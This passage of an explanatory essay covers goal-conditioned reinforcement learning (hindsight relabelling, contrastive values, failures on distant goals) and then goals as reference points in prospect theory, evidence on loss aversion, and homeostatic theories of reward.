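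They also prove that relabelling introduces no such bias in a deterministic world where the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. If the lift always stopped at floor 7, every ride would be the same, so choosing the goal after the ride could not favour some rides over others. This helps explain why the method worked so well for simulated robot arms, whose physics is largely deterministic.

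One correction, used in *USHER* (2022), keeps the relabelled records but uses importance sampling to give less weight to those that the selection method has made too common. In the lift example, the relabelled successes would count for less. The correction raised success rates in a range of environments with random outcomes.

### Learning without choosing the goal in hindsight

A different solution starts from Blier and colleagues' observation that every step reaches some possible goal. Blier and Ollivier turned this idea into an algorithm for choosing actions.

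In the simplest case, each of N states is a possible goal and all are equally likely. The algorithm learns q(s, a, g), which is N times the ordinary action value. For each recorded step from s to s′, it makes two changes:

q(s, a, s) ← q(s, a, s) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η · [γ · maxₐ′ q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)]

Here η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The first line adds the reward for the goal the agent achieved by being in s. The second line contains no reward. It passes back the next state's value for a goal g, which is drawn at random independently of the recorded step.

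The second line offsets the first, which can only raise an estimate. Suppose the episode in the five-cell corridor ends at the goal, so no future value follows. Each record of the agent in cell 5 raises the estimate for goal 5 by η. One time in five, the random goal is also cell 5, and the second line lowers the estimate by η times its current size. The two effects cancel on average when q is 5, which corresponds to the correct ordinary value of 1.

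The lift no longer looks reliable either. When the randomly chosen goal is floor 10, the recorded ride has a one-in-ten chance of having ended there, which is the lift's true success rate.

In continuous spaces, where noisy movements almost never hit an exact position, the algorithm learns a probability density instead. The density still ranks the actions correctly for any goal. Blier and Ollivier tested the method on noisy movement in four and six dimensions. Ordinary goal-conditioned learning failed in six dimensions because rewards were so rare, and hindsight experience replay failed once the freezing action was available. The new algorithm learned in both cases.

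However, it did not learn to push a box with the simulated robot arm, which hindsight experience replay could do. A goal drawn at random usually has little to do with the recorded step, so value spreads slowly from each goal to the states around it. Choosing more relevant goals would help, but is hard to do without bringing the bias back. For a nearly deterministic robot, the biased method is probably still the better choice.

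### Values from a classifier

Relabelling can also replace the Bellman update altogether. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to tell positive pairs from negative ones. A positive pair combines a state and action with a state that the agent reached later in the same run, while a negative pair combines them with a state drawn at random from all the data. The algorithm chooses the delay in a positive pair at random, with longer delays less likely, which has the same effect as discounting.

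With equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible classifier assigns each pair these odds of being positive:

odds(s, a, g) = p(g | s, a) / p(g)

The numerator is the probability of finding the agent in g after the random delay, and the denominator is how often g comes up in the random draws. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the numerator is an action value when the agent is rewarded for being in g. The denominator is the same for every action, so the agent can ignore it and choose the action with the highest odds.

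In the lift example, an agent that takes the lift has a 10% chance of being on floor 10 after the random delay. An agent that takes the stairs has a chance of 0.9⁷, or about 48%, because the delay must last at least eight steps. If floor 10 makes up 40% of the random draws, the odds are 0.25 for the lift and about 1.2 for the stairs, so the agent takes the stairs. Lucky lift rides still appear as positive pairs, but only as often as they happen.

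The classifier has a different weakness: its data come from an agent that was pursuing many goals, so p(g | s, a) mixes runs that aimed for g with runs that aimed elsewhere. In the corridor, the score of cell 4 for goal 5 also reflects runs in which the agent turned round and headed for cell 1. To prove that repeated training improves the policy, Eysenbach and colleagues had to discard runs whose probability would have been very different under the goal that the agent reached. Discarding these runs could hurt performance in practice, so their main experiments kept them.

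The method needs no reward function. In simulation, it was the only method compared that learned to move an object from one bin to another. Using only recorded data, it also beat all the other methods on five of six standard tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. On two separate sets of recordings from the largest maze, it scored 49% and 54%, while the best competitor scored 40% and 48%.

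### Distant goals

All these methods learn about a goal from runs that reached it, and this evidence is harder to use for more distant goals. Work from 2026 points to several separate causes.

The midpoint method of Jeon and Lee learns short stretches of a route before long ones. It succeeded 93% of the time in the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, compared with 79% for the best earlier methods. Success fell to 18% when they reversed the order, but only to 92% when they split the routes at random points instead of midpoints, so the order seems to matter much more than where the routes are split.

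To look for shortcuts, their method also relabels steps with goals from anywhere in the data. Without this relabeling, average success over ten standard tasks fell from 68% to 45%. Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than distance. On a task with eight cubes to arrange, the method succeeded only 5% of the time, while a method that generates intermediate goals succeeded 15% of the time.

Another cause is that a recorded action is a poor guide to reaching a goal that was reached many steps later. Suppose an agent starts in cell 3 of the corridor and chooses each step by tossing a coin. If it is in cell 4 after one step, that step must have been to the right. If it is in cell 4 after three steps, the probability that its first step was to the right is only 67%, and after five steps it is 60%. A policy that learns by copying the recorded action for each relabelled goal therefore gets less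 guidance the later the goal was reached.

In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) tested whether training on distant goals also harms the pursuit of nearby ones. They trained policies on goals at various distances, then had a perfect planner give each policy a series of nearby goals. The test was equally hard for every policy, but policies that copied recorded actions did much worse if they had trained on distant goals. Policies that also used learned values were affected less. Mixing in unrelated goals during training lowered performance similarly, which suggests that the problem is the lack of information in the goal rather than its distance.

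The affected policies also responded less to changes in the goal and more to changes in the agent's state, even when the goal was close. Zhou and colleagues countered this by training a second policy only on nearby goals and making the main policy respond to the agent's state similarly to the second. Success rose from 4% to 30% on a task with three cubes and from 40% to 57% with two. It reached only 3% with four cubes, so these skewed responses are at best part of the problem.

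A better description of the goal made little difference in one study. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, used mazes, where they could compute the exact distance between any two cells. They described each goal by its true distances to a set of landmarks, by learned estimates of these distances, or by random numbers that identified the goal's cell but carried no information about distance. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, success rates were 30.0%, 32.2% and 31.9%, respectively.

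The same random numbers raised success to about 71% when they described the agent's position instead. A simpler encoding of the agent's coordinates, which needs no map, raised it from 32% to 84%. Sakib and colleagues do not know why this works, and the benefit did not carry over to tasks with objects. The result does not conflict with the finding by Hyeon and colleagues that a poor goal encoding can ruin a policy. The agent could still tell from the random numbers which cell to go to, which it cannot do when an encoding gives goals on the left and right the same description.

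### Why particular goals fail

An average success rate can hide large differences between goals. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) studied agents in an 8-by-8 grid. The agents received a reward only when they reached the goal, and they did not use relabelling. Across twenty training runs that differed only in their random choices, the success rate averaged 44% and ranged from 26% to 67%.

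After training, each agent always moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest estimated value. For a given goal, each cell therefore has only one next cell, so the agent either reaches the goal or gets trapped in a loop. A single bad estimate can create such a loop. Suppose an agent in the corridor is heading for cell 5 and estimates the values of cells 1 to 5 as 0.80, 0.82, 0.75, 0.90 and 1. It reaches the goal from cells 3 and 4, but from cell 2 it steps back to cell 1, because 0.80 is more than 0.75, then returns to cell 2 and repeats this forever.

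Dash found that the arrows in the cells next to a goal help predict whether the agent will fail to reach it. If none of them point into the goal, no agent that starts elsewhere can get there. In the main experiment, Dash counted a goal as failed if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starting cells. Dash predicted failure whenever at most half of the neighboring cells had arrows pointing into the goal. This rule identified 93% of the failed goals, and 92% of its failure predictions were correct.

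The corridor example shows why the rule can miss failures. The only neighbour of cell 5 leads straight to it, but two of the other cells lead into a loop. Across all of Dash's experiments, which included a larger grid and one with walls, a single trap captured at least half of the cells in 54% of the pairings of trained agent and goal. In these cases, the agent reached the goal from only 7% of starting cells on average. Results can also differ greatly between nearby goals. One trained agent reached a goal near the middle of the grid from every starting cell but usually failed to reach another goal diagonally adjacent to it.

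## Goals as reference points between gains and losses

The agent in the corridor earns a reward of 0 whether it runs out of time one cell short of its goal or four. People don't seem to experience goals this way. For the marathon runner with a four-hour goal, 4:02 and 4:30 are both failures, but 4:30 probably feels much worse. A description of her reactions has to include whether she beat or missed her goal, and by how much. Psychologists found a formula for this in prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options.

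### The prospect theory value function

Prospect theory assumes that people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, such as the amount of money they already have. Let x be the outcome minus the reference point, so that a positive x is a gain and a negative x is a loss. The most widely used formula for how good or bad x feels is

v(x) = x^α if x is 0 or more

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α if x is below 0

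The exponent α controls how quickly people become less sensitive to further gains or losses, and λ (lambda) is the extra weight they give to losses. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) traces the standard figures, α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, to a 1992 paper by Tversky and Kahneman.

Economists call v a value function, but it is closer to a reward than to a value function in reinforcement learning, because it scores a single outcome without predicting future ones.

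The formula has three properties. *Reference dependence* means that the score depends only on the distance from the reference point. If an employee expected a 10% pay rise and gets 5%, x is negative, even though she earns more than before. *Loss aversion* means that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. With the standard figures, a gain of 10 scores 7.59 and a loss of 10 scores −17.07. *Diminishing sensitivity* means that each further unit of gain or loss matters less. The first 10 points of gain add 7.59 to the score and the next 10 add only 6.37. The first 10 points of loss subtract 17.07 and the next 10 subtract 14.34.

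Diminishing sensitivity makes the value curve concave above the reference point and convex below it. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe the result in *Choices, Values, and Frames* as risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses.

### Sally, Trish and the sit-ups

Most early work on prospect theory used the status quo as the reference point. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, proposed that a goal can take its place, and that the three properties of the value function (reference dependence, loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity) then apply relative to the goal. They used this to explain earlier findings about how goals affect people's feelings, effort, persistence and performance.

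Collins reproduces one of their scenarios in *Reference dependence*. Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39. Both are very tired after 35 and stop. Sally should feel good and Trish should feel bad, although both did 10 more than usual. If the status quo were the only reference point, they would be equally pleased.

The formula gives Sally 3.39 for being four above her goal, and Trish −7.62 for being four below hers. It also makes a prediction about effort. One more sit-up would raise Sally's score by 0.73 and Trish's by 1.70, so if they are equally tired, Trish has more reason to continue. Someone who is one sit-up short of her goal would gain 2.25 from the next one, while someone who is 25 short would gain only 1.35. (Tversky and Kahneman estimated their figures from gambles for money, so the exact numbers mean little for sit-ups,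 but the order is the same for any λ above 1 and any α between 0 and 1.)

This suggests that a distant goal is a poor motivator at the start. It may also explain why people divide large goals into small ones. *Savings subgoals and reference points* gives the example of someone who wants to save $3,000 for a used car and could instead aim for $60 a week, and suggests that $25 saved by giving up lattes may then feel like a more significant contribution. The formula is consistent with this, since the first $25 raises the score by about 19 when the goal is the car and by about 31 when it is the weekly amount.

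### One choice, three goals

A goal can also change which of two options is better. Suppose a player can take 10 points for sure or flip a coin for 20 points or nothing. Both options average 10 points. The table shows each option's value, calculated with the standard figures. The calculation weights each side of the coin at exactly one half, although full prospect theory also lets people over- or underweight probabilities.

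| Player's goal | 10 points for sure | Coin flip for 20 or 0 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.59 | 6.98 | Sure thing |
| 10 points | 0 | −4.74 | Sure thing |
| 20 points | −17.07 | −15.71 | Coin flip |

Suppose a player chooses between a certain 10 points and a coin flip that gives either 20 points or none. With a goal of 0, every point is a gain. The second 10 points add less value than the first 10, so the coin flip is worth less than the certain 10. With a goal of 20, the certain 10 guarantees a shortfall of 10, while the coin flip gives an even chance of no shortfall or a shortfall of 20. A shortfall of 20 is less than twice as bad as a shortfall of 10, so the player chooses the coin flip.

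This reversal comes entirely from diminishing sensitivity. With α = 1, the two options would tie at both goals, whatever the value of λ. Loss aversion plays no part, because λ doesn't appear when the goal is 0 and no outcome is a loss. When the goal is 20, every outcome is a loss or exactly meets the goal, so λ multiplies both scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

Loss aversion matters when the goal is 10 because the coin flip can end in a gain or a loss. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), both options would have a value of 0. Brown and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, researchers can measure loss aversion only with gambles that mix gains and losses.

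People with a demanding goal seem to take more risks. *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making* (Larrick, Heath and Wu, 2009) reports three experiments in which people who had a specific, challenging goal took more risks than people who were only told to do their best, both in negotiations and in other decisions.

### Runners, badges and batting averages

Hypothetical questions about sit-ups are weak evidence for how people react to goals they care about, so Markle, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied real marathon runners in *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*. They asked runners for their time goals, then compared how far each finishing time was from the goal with both the satisfaction the runner had predicted and the satisfaction the runner reported after the race. The analysis included 1,801 runners.

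Both measures showed loss aversion, since missing the goal by some number of minutes lowered satisfaction more than beating it by the same number raised it. But part of this difference came from a jump in satisfaction at the goal itself, which prospect theory doesn't predict. The curve v(x) has a kink at the reference point, where its slope changes, but no gap. With times in minutes, the standard formula assigns values that differ by less than 0.1 to beating the goal by one second and missing it by one second, while a ten-minute miss has a value of −17.07. A jump means that those two seconds matter much more than the formula predicts, which looks more like a private bonus for success.

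The runners' previous marathon times also affected their satisfaction. A runner can therefore be disappointed that she missed her goal and pleased that she improved, and her overall satisfaction reflects both.

Satisfaction need not affect how hard people try, so the bunching of marathon finishing times at round numbers is better evidence about effort. *Round Numbers as Goals* found similar patterns in other settings. Professional baseball players change their behaviour near the end of the season to finish with a batting average just above .300 instead of just below it. High school students were more likely to retake the SAT, an American university admissions test, if their score was just below a round number than just above one. In hypothetical scenarios, people said they would want to try harder if they were just short of a round number.

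*Goals as Reference Points: Empirical Evidence from a Virtual Reward System* tracked daily effort in an online question-and-answer community that awarded badges for contributions, and treated each badge as a goal. Users' contributions rose gradually in the days before they earned a badge, peaked on the day they earned it, and then declined, with the largest drop the next day. Active members seemed to focus more on the next badge they could earn than on higher-ranked ones further away.

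Diminishing sensitivity predicts this pattern, because each contribution is worth most near the goal. However, some of it could arise even if the badge didn't affect motivation. If a badge requires a certain number of contributions, a user is more likely to reach that number on a busy day. Busy days also tend to come in runs, so contributions could rise before the user earns the badge and fall afterward. The sharp drop on the following day is harder to explain this way, but I wouldn't treat the peak alone as strong evidence.

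The badge study also offers another way to read the S-shaped curve, in which the worth of an outcome could be the probability that it is good enough. If someone is unsure what level will count as a success but thinks levels around 100 are the most likely, this probability rises slowly at first, fastest near 100, and slowly again above it, giving it the same general shape as v(x). If they know the target is exactly 100, the curve becomes a single step from failure to success. A runner with a definite time goal may be close to this case, which would help explain the jump that Markle and colleagues found.

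### One success and one failure

People usually have several goals at once, and the simplest assumption is that their feelings about each goal add up. If a student beats a fitness goal by 10 units and misses an academic goal by 10 units, the standard formula gives a total of 7.59 − 17.07 = −9.48.

*Multiple Goals as Reference Points* tested this assumption in four studies of academic and fitness goals. Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity held for each goal separately, but succeeding at one goal and failing at the other felt worse than the sum of the separate pleasure and pain. Loss aversion on each goal can't explain this, because the sum already includes it. Failing at one goal seems to reduce the pleasure of achieving the other.

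To predict how someone feels about the whole outcome, a model therefore needs both a separate curve for each goal and a rule for combining them. Addition is the wrong rule, at least when the results are mixed. These studies measured feelings, so they don't establish whether people would also give up more than the formula predicts to avoid a mixed result.

### Goals, expectations and the status quo

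A goal is a level someone wants to reach, an expectation is a level they think they will reach, and the status quo is the level they are at now. All three can act as reference points, and the same outcome can be a gain relative to one and a loss relative to another. The runner's 4:05 fell short of her goal but beat her expectation. If she ran 4:20 last year, it was also a fifteen-minute improvement on the status quo.

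The status quo is the simplest reference point, but it often gives strange results. Collins asks whether the owner of a bike shop feels a loss with every bike sold. The owner presumably does not, even though the shop has one bike fewer, because they always intended to sell it.

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin use expectations instead. In their theory, an outcome c has a total worth of

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

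Here r is what the person expected, m(c) is the worth of the outcome in its own right, and μ is a gain-loss function with the same general shape as v. An employee who expected a 10% rise and gets 5% is glad of the money (the first term) but disappointed (the second). The sit-up scenarios involve only the second term. Without the first term, a person who misses a goal of a million dollars by one dollar would feel worse than someone who meets a goal of ten dollars, so the second term alone can't fully capture what the money is worth to them.

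Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, tested the theory with a tedious task. Participants counted zeros in tables for as long as they liked and earned money for each correct answer. At the end, a random draw gave them either these earnings or a fixed payment, with equal probability. The fixed payment was 3 euros for some participants and 7 euros for others, and they knew the amount before they started.

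In standard economics, the fixed payment shouldn't affect how long anyone works, because another table always brings the same half chance of the same extra money. But someone who has earned 4 euros and might instead receive a fixed 7 has reason to continue, because getting only the 4 euros would feel like a loss. If the fixed payment were 3 euros, more work would widen the gap between that payment and the earnings she might miss. The theory therefore predicts that people work more when the fixed payment is higher, and Abeler and colleagues found that participants with higher expectations did work longer and earn more.

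Beliefs about future wealth also seem to serve as reference points for financial decisions, as *When a Gain Becomes a Loss* found in experiments and a survey of 4,606 people. An investor who expects to become much richer may therefore treat a modest profit as a loss.

Goals and expectations are still different, though they are hard to tell apart in an experiment because people tend to expect to reach their goals and to set goals they think they can reach. Even in the counting task, some participants may have adopted the fixed payment as a target. But the two clearly differ in some cases. Young (2024) considers a student who gives too much weight to the effort of studying, and who might set a goal for the number of practice exams to complete. People systematically miss such goals. If the student knows that she does too, her goal is higher than the number she expects to complete, and may be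 useful for that reason.

The difference also matters for a learning system, because its expectations adjust to experience while its goal can stay fixed. An agent that always misses a fixed goal by the same amount would soon have no prediction errors but would still be below its goal.

### How much more do losses weigh?

Brown and colleagues note that the loss weight of 2.25 was the median in a study of 25 graduate students, who chose between hypothetical gambles. Economists still use it in simulations of financial markets.

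Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) later combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*. They found an average λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This range describes uncertainty about the average, and individual estimates vary more widely. In an earlier working paper version, the median was only 1.69, below the average because a few very high estimates pulled the average up, but about 94% of the estimates were above 1.

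Other researchers got much lower figures by being more selective. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, used only published experiments with mixed gambles for which they could obtain the original data. They fitted one model to all the data, instead of averaging estimates from different models, and found a λ of 1.31 across 17 articles. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a paper on decision biases in language models, reports an even lower figure from Yechiam and Zeif, who reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues. For gambles with equally large gains and losses, presented in no particular order, they found a λ of 1.07, not significantly different from 1.

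The choice of gambles could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose an experiment offers gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20. A gain of $10 is one of the smaller gains, while a loss of $10 is about average. If people judge amounts partly by comparing them with recent ones, the loss will seem larger, and the experimenter will measure loss aversion. Walasek and Stewart showed in 2015 that they could make measured loss aversion disappear or reverse by changing the ranges of gains and losses.

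André and De Langhe disputed this finding. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, a reply to them, maintains that the ranges affect which gambles people accept, but concludes that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. If λ is unreliable, neither the low estimates nor the high ones are good evidence about whether people are loss averse.

Brown and colleagues also point out that if α differs between gains and losses, λ depends on the units of the amounts. For example, suppose the exponent is 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. A person whose λ is 1.2 with amounts in dollars then has a λ of 1.0 with the same amounts in cents. Her choices are the same, but she counts as loss averse only when the amounts are in dollars. The formula above avoids this problem by using the same exponent for gains and losses.

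Gal and Rucker object to the general principle of loss aversion as well as the numbers. Collins reports in *The case against loss aversion* that Gal denies that people have any general tendency to avoid losses more vigorously than they pursue gains. Gal and Rucker want researchers to ask when losses weigh more and when gains do, instead of assuming an answer.

*Higgins and Liberman 2018 reply to Gal* (2019), an outline of a response by two psychologists, concedes much of this. It says that people are more sensitive to changes near a reference point, but that this can apply equally to gains and losses. Someone who barely catches a train enjoys it more than someone who catches it easily, and someone who barely misses it is more upset than someone who was far too late. Both reactions are stronger near the line between catching and missing the train, but the pain need not exceed the pleasure.

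The reference point may determine whether gains or losses weigh more. In *Reference point theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) test for loss aversion by comparing how people feel about the outcome they expected, a better one and an equally distant worse one. People are loss averse if the worse outcome changes their feelings more than the better one does, and gain seeking if the better one changes them more. In earlier experiments, Mellers and colleagues (2021) varied whether the expected outcome was good or bad, using exam grades of B or D, exercise goals of 27 or 7 sit-ups, and headphone prices of $120 or $310. People were loss averse when the reference point was positive and gain seeking when it was negative.

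Diminishing sensitivity can produce this pattern without extra weight on losses (λ = 1) if outcomes are measured from a neutral point, where people feel neither good nor bad. Someone who expects +10 gains 6.37 in value by moving up to +20 and loses 7.59 by falling to 0, so she looks loss averse. Someone who expects −10 gains 7.59 by moving up to 0 and loses 6.37 by falling to −20, so she looks gain seeking. A student who expects a D may therefore care more about getting a C than about avoiding an F.

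*Learning to win by fearing to lose* (2026) reports a field experiment that assigned university students to scoring framed as gains, losses, or a mixture. Framing scores as losses improved performance throughout the semester and on final assessments, and the effect didn't fade. This is good evidence that the framing of a score can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains by a fixed factor, because losing points might also make students pay closer attention to their work.

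I think losses often weigh more than gains in these experiments, but not by a fixed factor of 2.25. Nearly all of the estimates come from gambles for money and other choices that have little to do with personal goals. The marathon and two-goal studies did ask about goals, and both found loss aversion in people's feelings rather than in their choices. A low average for money gambles wouldn't contradict them.

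### If loss aversion is weak

If the sceptics are right and λ is close to 1, the player with a goal of 0 would still take the 10 points and the player with a goal of 20 would still flip the coin, because λ had no effect on either choice. But λ does affect how high a goal has to be before the player gambles. The next table gives the approximate goal at which the coin flip becomes better, with α kept at 0.88.

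| Estimate of the loss weight | λ | Coin flip is better for goals above |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students | 2.25 | 16.6 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | 16.2 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | 13.2 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 10.6 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | 10 |

A player who weighs losses heavily takes the sure 10 points even when her goal is 15, because she would rather be 5 short than risk being 15 short. Without loss aversion, she gambles as soon as her goal exceeds 10. The disputed value of λ therefore matters only for moderately ambitious goals, between 10 and about 17 in this example. For a goal of 20, all five rows give the same choice.

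The reversal does depend on diminishing sensitivity, for which the evidence is broader. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. They left out loss aversion because Brown and colleagues had already covered it. On average, sensitivity diminished more strongly than in the standard formula, corresponding to an exponent of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. With a goal of 0, the sure thing then scores 26% more than the coin flip, compared with 9% when the exponent is 0.88.

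Averages of this kind don't predict individual studies well. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports vast differences between studies, which the studies' recorded features mostly don't explain. The best predictors were features of the experiment and the measurement, such as whether participants chose between two options or worked through a list. Prospect theory gives no reason why these should matter. Still, Imai and colleagues estimate about a 95% probability that a new study would find diminishing sensitivity for gains. That estimate applies to money, usually measured from zero. Nobody has assembled comparable evidence for personal goals.

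Setting λ to 1 weakens the predictions about effort more than those about satisfaction. With λ = 2.25, one more sit-up was worth 1.70 to Trish, who was four short of her goal, and 0.73 to Sally, who was four above hers. With λ = 1, the values are 0.76 and 0.73. Trish would still be less satisfied than Sally, but she would have almost no extra reason to go on. The formula would still predict the most effort close to the goal, as in the badge study, but it would predict about as much effort just above the goal as just below it.

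People often do seem to ease off after reaching a goal, which needs another explanation, and the jump in the marathon data is a good candidate. Assume that reaching a goal brings a bonus in satisfaction, and that otherwise every unit counts the same, with no loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. The bonus gives a walker who has done 9,900 of a planned 10,000 steps an extra reason to continue, which disappears once the goal is reached. It also affects the choice between 10 points and the coin flip. For a goal of 10 or less, the sure thing guarantees the bonus. For a goal above 10 and up to 20, only the coin flip offers a chance of it, so the player gambles even though lost and gained points count equally.

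## How people turn goals into rewards

A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives every change in the score as a reward because its designers built it that way. A person playing the same game only sees digits change on a screen, and those changes are rewarding only if the person cares about the score. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, use the game to illustrate what they call the reward paradox. Theories of reinforcement learning assume that rewards come from the world, but the world provides only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the animal itself must assign value to them.

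Evolution could have solved this by linking certain sensations to reward, and it partly has for needs such as hunger. But a fixed link can't explain why a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. A theorist could make hunger, nerves and moral convictions part of the state, just as the pair (s, g) made the goal part of the state in the corridor. Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to defend for moods and convictions than for hunger, because moods and convictions are hardly features of an external environment. Including them is still mathematically possible, but the larger state also needs a rule that assigns it a reward, and the paradox is about where that rule comes from.

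Real rewards also accumulate. Food stays in the body and money stays in the bank, and both can change what the next meal or coin is worth. A game-playing program, by contrast, uses its points only to update its estimates. Laboratory experiments tend to hide this effect of accumulation. For example, researchers usually end a session when a monkey working for sips of liquid is no longer thirsty.

### Hunger, thirst and setpoints

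Juechems and Summerfield propose that reward is progress towards a setpoint, a desired level of some internal quantity. They take the mathematics from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, who developed it for quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar. (Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps such quantities within narrow limits.) The animal's drive is the distance between its current internal state H and its setpoint H*:

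D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, h₁* is its setpoint, and so on. The exponents n and m are free to vary. With n = m = 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. An outcome that changes the internal state from H to H′ brings a reward of

r = D(H) − D(H′)

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The table gives the reward for several things it could do next.

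| Outcome | Distance from setpoint (water, food) | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats 1 unit | 4, 2 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Drinks 1 unit | 3, 3 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| Drinks 4 units | 0, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Drinks 8 units | 4 too much, 3 | 5 | 0 |

A unit of water is worth more than a unit of food because the animal is more thirsty than hungry. If it were 4 units short of both, a unit of either would be worth the same, but one unit of each would bring a reward of 1.41, compared with only 1.18 for two units of food. Juechems and Summerfield therefore expect animals with several needs to prefer a mix of resources. They cite early conditioning experiments in which animals valued a signal for both food and water more than a signal for only one.

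If the animal in the table drinks its four units one at a time, they bring rewards of 0.76, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16, and a fifth unit would bring −0.16. The rewards shrink because hunger accounts for more and more of the remaining distance. Without hunger, every unit would bring a reward of 1 until the thirst was gone. The laboratory monkey is roughly in this situation, which is why researchers can usually treat the amount of liquid as the reward.

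This is the reverse of the pattern in prospect theory, where the next sit-up was worth most to someone just short of her goal. But the homeostatic formula can produce that pattern too. For an animal with a single need, setting n = 1 and m = 2 makes the last of four units worth 1 and the first only 0.27. Until someone sets the exponents, the theory allows effort to either rise or fade near a goal.

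### Why the path matters

Maximizing reward and keeping the body stable sound like different aims, but Keramati and Gutkin prove that the same behaviour achieves both, provided the animal discounts future rewards. A short calculation shows why. Write D₀ for the drive now, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. Each reward is the difference between two successive drives, so the return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

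The animal can't change D₀, so it can increase the return only by reducing the sum in the last bracket, which adds up all later deviations from the setpoint, discounting those further in the future more heavily.

Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel and only the first and last remain. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 4 to 0 and then returns to 4, while another's rises from 4 to 8 and then returns to 4. Their rewards are 4 and −4 for the first animal and −4 and 4 for the second. Both sums are 0, although the second animal may have nearly died. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.4 and −0.4. (A similar cancellation is behind potential-based shaping, a way for designers to reward progress without changing the best policy.)

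Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards in order to stay stable. This conclusion depends on their choice to base reward on changes in drive. If an animal instead received a reward of −D at every step, where D is its current drive, it would avoid a path that strays far from the setpoint even without discounting, because it would be penalized for every step it spent there.

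The theory can also explain how animals learn to act before anything is wrong. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals were injected with it every day after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response from the homeostatic reward, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the setpoint over the day.

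### Setpoints and thresholds

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form setpoints for financial stability, moral worth and professional status as well as for food and warmth. They argue that a school student choosing a career picks a desired state, such as being a lawyer, and then does whatever brings her closer to it. To find the most rewarding future, she would have to imagine an impossibly large number of them.

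In an experiment on this idea, Juechems asked people to stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. They were paid according to the number of whichever animal the zoo had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2 units. Participants gave about equal weight to which animal they had fewer of and to how many of each were on offer. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that researchers associate with value, reflected how much a choice reduced the imbalance, whatever the total number of animals. But the payment rule rewarded balance, so the choices alone don't show that people seek balance for its own sake.

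Many ambitions also differ from body temperature in having a threshold rather than a setpoint. Deviating from a setpoint is bad in either direction, whereas going past a threshold is good, or at least harmless. If four hours were a setpoint for the marathon runner, she would be as unhappy with 3:58 as with 4:02.

Whether a goal is a setpoint or a threshold can change which risks are worth taking. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of energy to survive a cold night. One feeding place always provides 8 units, and another provides 4 or 12 with equal probability. If 10 is a setpoint and drive is the distance from it, the first place is better, because it leaves the bird 2 units away while the second leaves it 4 units away on average. If 10 is the threshold for survival, the second place is better, because it gives the bird an even chance of living while the first means certain death.

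Birds take more risks when they feed at dusk. Juechems and Summerfield count this as support for their framework, with the energy the bird needs as its setpoint. The example suggests that simple distance from the setpoint isn't enough to explain the behavior, and that the worth of energy must change sharply at the critical level. Even if any surplus were ignored, distance would still favor the safe place, where the average shortfall is 2 units, compared with 3 at the risky one.

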